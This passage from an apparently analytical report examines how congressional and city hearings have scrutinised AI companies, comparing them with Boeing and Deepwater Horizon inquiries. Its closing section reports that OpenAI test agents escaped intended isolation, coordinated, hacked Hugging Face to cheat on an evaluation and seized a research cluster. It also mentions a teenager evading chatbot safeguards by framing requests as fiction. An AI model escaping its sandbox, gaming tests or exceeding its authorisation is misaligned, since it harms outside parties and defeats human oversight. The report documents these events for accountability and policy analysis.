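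Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the most specific warning. His company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said existing models could supply some of the missing knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably", and he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years. He wanted the law to require safety tests before release, some of them by outside experts and government specialists, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing. He also admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that developers could not easily find every dangerous behaviour before releasing a model widely.

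The senators had to take Amodei's summary of the study on trust. It gained some support in May 2025, within the period he had named, when Anthropic released a model under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. This was again the company's own judgement, and it fell well short of showing that a model could supply every missing step.

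Two computer scientists testified beside him. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal called for licences and for limits on who can use powerful systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a mandatory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers. Three years later OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into computers at Hugging Face.

At the hearing, Hawley asked Amodei who owned Anthropic. Amodei could not remember the exact size of Google's stake and guessed "low double digits". Hawley then cited press reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least 10 percent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. The committee could have learned the size of the stake by requesting Anthropic's ownership records before the hearing.

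The hearings led to some legislative proposals. Witnesses agreed that AI companies should not be protected by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal and Hawley then introduced a bill to deny AI companies that protection. In September 2023 they also published a framework for an AI law that included a licensing body. Congress enacted neither the bill nor the framework.

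### Closed forums and a roadmap

On 12 September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, William Dally, testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee. The Senate held its first AI Insight Forum the next day (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised the forums to educate senators faster than ordinary hearings could, and the Senate had held nine by December.

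Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. The meeting was closed to the press and public. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was letting monopolists advise it in private.

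Privacy may have made some participants more candid, as it can in staff interviews. But the forums left no public transcript, so nobody can hold executives to what they told the senators. Raising a hand in support of an unspecified role for government also commits a company to very little.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy. It covered subjects from copyright to elections and included a spending target that Congress has done little to meet. It left most decisions to the Senate's committees and asked them to work out when the law should require developers to evaluate a model before release. The roadmap set no deadlines and did not recommend the licensing agency that Altman had asked for a year earlier.

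Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, later said it had approved seven AI bills that year, including one on technical standards. The bills stalled in the final weeks of that Congress, and she suggested that Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, had not been ready to negotiate.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His order defined those models by computing power, the measure Altman had called easiest. Others had proposed the same measure, so Altman's testimony may not have been the source. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

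### Altman returns in 2025

By the time Altman testified again, on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race", meaning the race with China. The other witnesses were Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The four companies did business with one another, and the panel included no independent critic like Marcus.

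Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, recorded a marked change in what Altman said about regulation.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | An agency should license the most capable models | A heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Government should set tests that models must pass before release | Industry should work out standards first, and government can adopt them later |
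| Outside testing | The law should require independent audits | Outside testers are a "critical part" of OpenAI's own process |
| State laws | Hardly discussed | Fifty sets of rules would be "quite bad" |

The contrast is a little less stark in context. Altman said "disastrous" in reply to a leading question from Cruz about copying the European Union. When the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and when Senator Peter Welch compared licensing AI to licensing nuclear reactors in 2023, Altman called it "a great analogy".

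Altman may simply have been adapting to the committee. In his opening statement, Cruz attacked audits and certification as paternalism and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them. Altman then set aside his prepared remarks, said Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis. He added that he didn't want to live in Europe either. OpenAI also needed the government's goodwill, because it wanted quick permits and plentiful electricity for Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project.

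Altman explained that he had changed his mind. He told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He could point to some new experience, since OpenAI was releasing products later in Europe because of the rules there, and American states were considering dozens of AI bills. His concern about China was not entirely new, because he had told Welch in 2023 that a badly designed agency might let China get ahead.

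Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Altman had justified licensing in 2023 by the power of future models, and models were much more powerful by 2025, so his argument should have become stronger. But OpenAI had also resisted specific rules before the change of government. In 2022 it urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as high-risk, and in August 2024, while Democrats held the White House, it opposed a California bill on safety testing. Blumenthal had said in 2023 that many industries tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules". OpenAI's record suggests that it, too, found it easier to support regulation in general than a particular bill.

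Only OpenAI's internal records could show how much the change reflected conviction rather than tactics. A committee would want to know, for example, whether the company had ever drafted a licensing law it was willing to be bound by.

### Huang's refusal

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI and the economy on 11 June 2026. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that he had refused to come, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, and Warren wanted to ask Huang about sales to China.

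Huang had said there was no evidence that buyers were diverting chips to China. He had also said that the Chinese military did not want them. Warren cited federal prosecutors' allegations that billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers had reached China unlawfully. She complained that Huang would not repeat his claims under oath. David Feith, a former member of Trump's National Security Council, told her that the country should be "very worried" about chips reaching China, and he supported three bills to restrict or track such exports.

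Warren also suggested that Nvidia's donations to Trump's projects had bought it looser export rules, but she gave no evidence of a bargain. Huang was not there to answer, so the disputes over where the chips had gone and over his company's influence remained unresolved, though his absence is not evidence that Warren was right about either.

As a member of the minority, Warren could not compel Huang to attend. She had written to the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, three days earlier to complain that key witnesses were missing. She named the Treasury and commerce secretaries but not Huang (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

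Huang seems to have suffered little for refusing to appear. An executive who stays away from a hearing after a disaster has to explain himself to victims' families, but no comparable group was waiting in the hearing room in June 2026. Stanciuc reported that Huang was due to meet the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee the following month, and an executive who can make his case to senators privately has less reason to take hostile questions at a public hearing.

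### What became of the executives' assurances

Some of what Altman told senators is specific enough to check. In May 2023 Hawley asked whether he would pause AI development. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He seems to have kept to this. That November he told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on GPT-5. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next major model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

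Altman told Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI had no advertising business and so no reason to maximise the time people spent on ChatGPT. Ossoff had raised the subject because he was worried about children. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Altman had not broken a promise, but senators could no longer rely on the reason he had given them for treating OpenAI differently from a social media company.

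At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would release a leading open model that summer, which outside developers could download and adapt. OpenAI had already announced the plan in March, so the hearing did not cause it. The company released two open models in August, and independent tests placed the larger one slightly behind the best Chinese models.

OpenAI's structure is a more complicated case. In 2023 Altman emphasised that a nonprofit governed the company, and Booker praised its cap on investors' profits. Two years later Altman assured Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester that the nonprofit would survive a planned restructuring. The nonprofit did survive the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025. It kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake of about 26 percent, but the cap on profits ended. The attorneys general of California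 and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change, and they deserve more credit than the Senate for what remained of the old structure.

None of these outcomes shows a senator changing OpenAI's behaviour. Altman mostly described plans or arrangements the company already had, and no committee could make him keep to them.

### Who learned and who set the agenda

Several observers thought the early hearings were useful. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, praised the witnesses and senators in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for a substantive discussion of existential risk. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the day after Altman's first appearance, took his testimony as a sign of how important and sensitive the technology had become.

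The transcripts suggest that senators learned something. In May, Blumenthal asked about product labels for AI and said that licensing and a new agency raised hard questions. By July, he had decided that an agency was necessary and listed specific duties for it. His questions had improved, though the lesson he drew was not necessarily right. By then, he and his colleagues had heard from independent scientists as well as companies. Former AI company insiders testified in September 2024, and bereaved parents a year later.

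The opposing view is that executives taught senators to see the problem as the companies did. Pillsbury, a law firm, observed that senators who supported an AI agency in May 2023 were echoing Altman's testimony. But Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the previous year, and Graham reached the idea through his own comparison with nuclear power, so Altman was partly agreeing with what senators already believed. His influence is easier to see in how senators used their time. Some of the time they used to discuss future licences could have gone to OpenAI's training data, which the company already had and could have described.

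The 2025 hearing is better evidence for this view, and the chair shaped it at least as much as the companies did. Cruz chose the theme and attacked regulation before any witness spoke. The executives asked for faster permits, more electricity and a single set of light federal rules. At the end, Cruz asked whether they would support a ten-year "learning period", during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulations, or some other way for federal law to override state rules. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one federal approach, and the others broadly agreed.

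Two weeks later the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after state officials and child-safety groups campaigned against it. The companies could influence what a committee discussed without controlling how the Senate voted. But Congress still had not created the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023, and OpenAI remained free to decide when a model was safe enough to test or release.

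## Testimony by former employees and bereaved families

Executives mostly tell a committee about their company's policies. People who have worked there can say whether anyone follows those policies and which records would show it. The House committee got Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised representatives from a whistleblower, and might not otherwise have known to ask for it.

An insider usually sees only one part of a company. A mechanic may know that his shift skipped a check without knowing why a manager allowed it. Confidentiality agreements can keep former employees quiet. Current employees risk their jobs by testifying, so most witnesses have already left the company, and what they know gradually goes out of date. Some are also suing the company or campaigning for a new law. A committee has to check their accounts against records and inspections, as it would an executive's.

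### Witnesses from the factory and the rig

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton until August 2018. On 11 December 2019 he told the House Transportation Committee that the factory had fallen badly behind while Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. He said parts arrived late and exhausted employees did jobs out of order. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he had emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping production. He wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Pierson said that when he later pointed out that the armed forces stopped work over smaller problems, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

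The email proves that Pierson warned Boeing before either crash. His suspicion that factory conditions contributed to the crashes has weaker support. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a second-hand replacement that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. Ethiopia's investigators did blame an electrical defect introduced during production for the second crash, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

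After the door-plug accident of 2024, an FAA audit found many failures in Boeing's control of manufacturing, much like the problems Pierson had described. The audit came more than five years later, but it made his account of 2018 more believable. In April 2024 he also told a Senate subcommittee that the missing records on the door plug existed, that he had given them to the FBI, and that Boeing was engaged in a criminal cover-up. But the NTSB found that nobody had made such a record.

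Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer still working for Boeing, testified at the same Senate hearing on 17 April 2024. Workers must fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch where sections of the 787's fuselage join. Salehpour said they had instead forced sections together and left gaps unfilled. He also said managers had told him to shut up, threatened him and moved him to another aircraft programme.

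Boeing stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022 while it dealt with gaps and other defects, which supports Salehpour's account of the gaps. He also warned that the gaps could wear out the fuselage early and make it break apart. Boeing replied that it had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights without finding fatigue. That is substantial evidence against his warning, although the test airframe may not have had the worst gaps.

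Stephen Stone, a labourer on the Deepwater Horizon, told the House Judiciary Committee on 27 May 2010 that the crew had stopped drilling four times in 20 days because drilling mud was leaking into the rock. The National Commission later confirmed that the well had repeatedly lost mud, and that a loss on 9 April had made BP stop short of its planned depth. Stone also said that days after the explosion, a Transocean representative offered him $5,000 for his lost belongings and asked him to sign a statement that he had not been injured. Reporters obtained similar forms that other survivors had signed.

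Pierson, Salehpour and Stone were all more reliable about what they had seen at work than about what it caused or might cause. A committee can use such testimony to decide what to investigate, but it needs specialists to establish how serious a defect is.

### The families of the 737 MAX victims

Bereaved relatives usually start out knowing nothing about a company's engineering. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and Michael Stumo, who lost his daughter, testified to a House subcommittee in July 2019. They argued that the FAA should have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. Five months later, the committee published the FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes, which supported their argument that the agency had known of a serious risk and let the aircraft keep flying.

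The families contributed mostly by being persistent. For almost two years they met legislators, sat behind witnesses holding photographs of the dead, and pressed the Senate to act after the House had passed its bill. Legislators from both parties credited them when the certification law passed in December 2020. This is weak evidence of influence, since politicians tend to thank bereaved families anyway, but the families did help keep attention on the subject after news coverage declined.

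Testimony by bereaved families does not always lead to legislation, however. Keith Jones, whose son Gordon died on the Deepwater Horizon, testified at the same hearing as Stone and asked Congress to change the old rules that limit what families can recover for a death at sea. The House passed a bill to do so, but the Senate never did. In 2022, families of the MAX crash victims opposed exempting the last two versions of the aircraft from the crew-alerting deadline, but Congress granted the exemption.

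### AI insiders before the Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most specific claims. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outsider could not have known this and an executive would be unlikely to volunteer it, but senators had no audit or security log they could use to verify his account.

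Saunders also said he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions about its most powerful systems. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Altman later described the promise as covering safety work across the whole company, which would make it much easier to keep.

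Saunders also said that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This claim was easy to check because OpenAI had published the finding itself five days earlier.

The other witnesses spoke more about incentives. Helen Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. She told senators that a company's internal safeguards were fragile when a lot of money was at stake, and that outsiders underestimated how seriously AI companies took the goal of matching human intelligence. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed as co-leader of its ethical AI team in 2021, wanted companies to document their training data and testing more carefully. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta before the company broke up the team, called voluntary self-regulation a myth.

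Google had dismissed Mitchell, and Toner had lost a dispute with Altman, so both might have resented their former companies. But the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman is public knowledge, and it supports Toner's point that the board had less control than OpenAI's structure implied.

The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that its board's safety committee would become independent of Altman and gain the power to delay releases. The timing suggests a link to the hearing, but the committee was due to report after a 90-day review that began in May, so OpenAI would probably have made an announcement at about that time anyway.

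### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts on X, writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to win the race because a rival would be less responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

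Two people still at Anthropic partly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research into making AI systems do what people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Nolan pointed out that earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but senior colleagues who were staying had not supported them.

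The endorsements are good evidence of what some of Anthropic's safety researchers believed, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day can share a mistake.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

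The resignation probably affected when the executives spoke, but they had other reasons to act. Both companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their testing. Coxon had not yet testified, so his testimony cannot have prompted the pledges. He had reached the public without a committee, although most employees who resign do not get such a large audience.

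### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified on 5 October 2026, before the New York City Council rather than Congress. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, was promoting ten AI bills, including one to pay whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines and another to require outside approval of AI systems and a human-operated "kill switch". All 51 members could take part. The session lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

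Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, which could end in extinction. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at the leading companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor with access to a company's records could test this by measuring how much of the code employees review and how often they catch errors. The forecast of extinction received far more attention, although nobody can check it in that way.

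Five days after testifying to the Senate, Daniel Kokotajlo warned that companies might think they had solved a safety problem when they had "applied some duct tape that will fall off later" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). He used the Hugging Face breach as an example and said OpenAI had taken days to discover it. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and by then ran a forecasting organisation. He was relying on what OpenAI had published about the breach, as any well-informed outsider could.

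Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, gave a firsthand account of opposing a contract between Google and the Pentagon that he said had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Gioino reported that Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives, and that Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. Turner's account is one-sided, but he names the people and the document, so a committee could ask Google for the emails and the date of each step.

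OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to send representatives to testify under oath, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none could. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know the chance of catastrophe, and that it didn't matter whether it was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

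Dwyer had a point, because nobody knows how to calculate such a number reliably. More usefully, she told the council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. A committee could ask to see that case for OpenAI's latest model and ask who inside the company had reviewed it. Anthropic's Logan Graham made a vaguer commitment, welcoming "smart regulation" and a role for state and local governments.

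The council could compel witnesses, and it used this power more readily than Congress has with AI companies. It subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, while Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because he can tell a former employer that he had no choice. The council also subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which did not appear. Menin then planned to go to court, Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, and the company testified 11 days later, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). Menin credited the subpoena and the threat of legal action for the company's appearance but called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

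### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). His refusal shows that he was sincere, but not that his predictions were right.

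The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

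Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July, asking among other things whether it would enforce such agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent his own letter on 1 August, after former employees had complained to the securities regulator that their contracts discouraged them from reporting to the government. OpenAI confirmed to the senators in writing that it had dropped the terms, and that written answer will make it harder for the company to bring them back quietly. The letters cannot have caused the change, because by then OpenAI had been releasing people from the terms for two months. Press reports based on an insider's refusal and on leaked documents explain it much better.

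OpenAI's retreat also solved only part of the problem. Afterward, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but might still be sued for revealing the evidence.

### Parents and the safety of teenagers

On 16 September 2025 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley heard from three parents. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell had died by suicide in 2024 after a long attachment to a chatbot from Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. A mother from Texas testified anonymously about harm to her son.

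These parents had the kind of evidence that relatives of air-crash victims rarely have. Raine could show what ChatGPT had told his son without a committee obtaining company documents, because he had found the conversations on Adam's phone. Such transcripts cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court and said that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to seek help, though it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

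Both companies announced protections for teenagers around the time of the hearing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI, which says it will introduce parental controls |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children |
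| 16 September | Altman announces a system to estimate users' ages and stricter rules for teenagers, and the parents testify hours later |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October | California enacts safety rules for companion chatbots |
| 28 October | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

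The Raines' lawsuit is a better explanation for the parental controls than the hearing, since OpenAI promised them on the day the family sued. The cause of Altman's 16 September announcement is less clear. He said ChatGPT would stop discussing suicide with teenagers even in creative writing, which closely matched the family's complaint that Adam had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing a story. But that complaint was already in the lawsuit, so Altman could have been responding to either the lawsuit or the hearing. The hearing most likely determined the date of the announcement and may have influenced how much OpenAI promised.

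Character.AI had faced Garcia's lawsuit since October 2024 and responded with warnings and tools for parents, while still letting teenagers chat freely. It ended those chats only after the FTC inquiry, further lawsuits, the hearing, and a bill that would have banned them. When it announced the decision, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The bill came the day before the announcement and closely matched the change, so Congress deserves some credit, but no one outside the company can say how much.

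According to Lau and colleagues, California enacted Adam's Law in September 2026, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child-safety audits. Unlike the companies' announcements, the audits could eventually show whether the measures work.

### Legal protection for people who speak

A 2000 law known as AIR21 protects airline employees and some contractors from retaliation for reporting safety violations. The 2020 certification law extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. A worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate the worker and restore lost pay. The extension is one of the clearer effects inside Boeing of the MAX inquiry, since only Congress could have changed the statute.

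AIR21 complaints can take years to resolve. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, filed one in 2017, and his case was still unresolved when he died in March 2024. The law also focuses on reports of violations, so an engineer who warned that MCAS was dangerous but thought it met the rules might have had trouble claiming protection.

That weakness matters more for AI, because AI companies have few rules to break. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government before the Hugging Face breach that a test could endanger the public. Federal protections for private employees generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that a company has broken the law, although New York goes further. California's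 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against him. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may keep quiet.

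In May 2025, Grassley and five senators from both parties, including Hawley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. They could report the danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive twice the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

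The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. It was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

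## Congress and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the closest AI counterpart so far to the Macondo blowout and the 737 MAX crashes. A company lost control of something it was testing, another business suffered as a result, and legislators had a specific event to ask about. The breach injured nobody and did far less damage than either of the earlier disasters.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack into software. It ran them as AI agents, which use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks over many steps, and it had lowered the safeguards that restrict its public products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’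 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that studies AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

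Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, and it disclosed its involvement the next day. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI says the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July, and the tests resumed. At BP and Boeing, too, warnings had not reached the people who needed them.

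### Six weeks of letters

The first formal request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they expressed concern that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack as it happened and pointed out that safeguards on AI models can stop security staff from using those models to investigate an attack. The request carries some weight because it came from both parties, but it set no deadline and did not ask for documents.

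On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 23 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The best ones asked for facts that company records could settle. They asked when OpenAI first learned of the breach, how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities), and who had made that decision. Other questions followed up press reports, including a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. The members also asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident.

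Casar's group sent similar questions to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems. In a third letter, they asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Stanciuc noted that Johnson had met Altman in June and had called the meeting productive.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to Casar (2026), the company pointed members to material that was already public, including a conference talk, its own report of 26 August and METR's investigation. It did not supply the logs. News coverage, such as Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), focused on a promise of "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI had already announced that work on 26 August.

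Casar wrote back on 2 September with nine points that he considered unanswered. Several should have been easy to settle:

- how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission
- how the company had classified the models, and on what date
- how many times models had exceeded their limits in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach

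A spokesperson had already told Bloomberg that OpenAI was in contact with law enforcement, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Oddly, the company named no agency when members of Congress asked. Casar also asked what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, and whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action.

Some of Casar's demands were less reasonable. He asked whether OpenAI would commit to safeguards that guarantee no recurrence, which no company could honestly promise. Publishing complete logs might also expose security weaknesses that others could use. OpenAI could have avoided that risk by showing the logs to committee staff in confidence, as the House Transportation Committee had kept some of Boeing's papers private, but Casar's inquiry was not part of a committee investigation. He gave OpenAI until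 15 September to answer in full and told Anthropic that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions put to it, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

Two senators sent letters on 9 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI seven questions, partly because outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked when the company had learned that its agents were using such sites and why it had not disclosed this. He also asked when OpenAI's board-level safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Honest answers would show whether news of such problems reached OpenAI's leadership.

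Hawley dated his letter the same day and announced his investigation on 10 September. He asked for answers to 16 questions, internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. His request came closest to the records request DeFazio sent Boeing in 2019. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report and given outside investigators too little access.

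### An accident investigation on the company's terms

The United States has no AI equivalent of the NTSB, which decides for itself what to examine after a crash. OpenAI instead negotiated an investigation of the breach with METR. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated without payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

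Critics have described the limits on this investigation in three different ways, all accurate. Kokotajlo complained of six days on site, which the investigators spent at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Casar complained of a window from 26 June to 13 July, the 18-day period OpenAI allowed them to examine. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, complained of a single week of data. METR explained that virtually all the agent transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later, when the test that led to the attack began, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's summary, gives only the period from 7 to 13 July.

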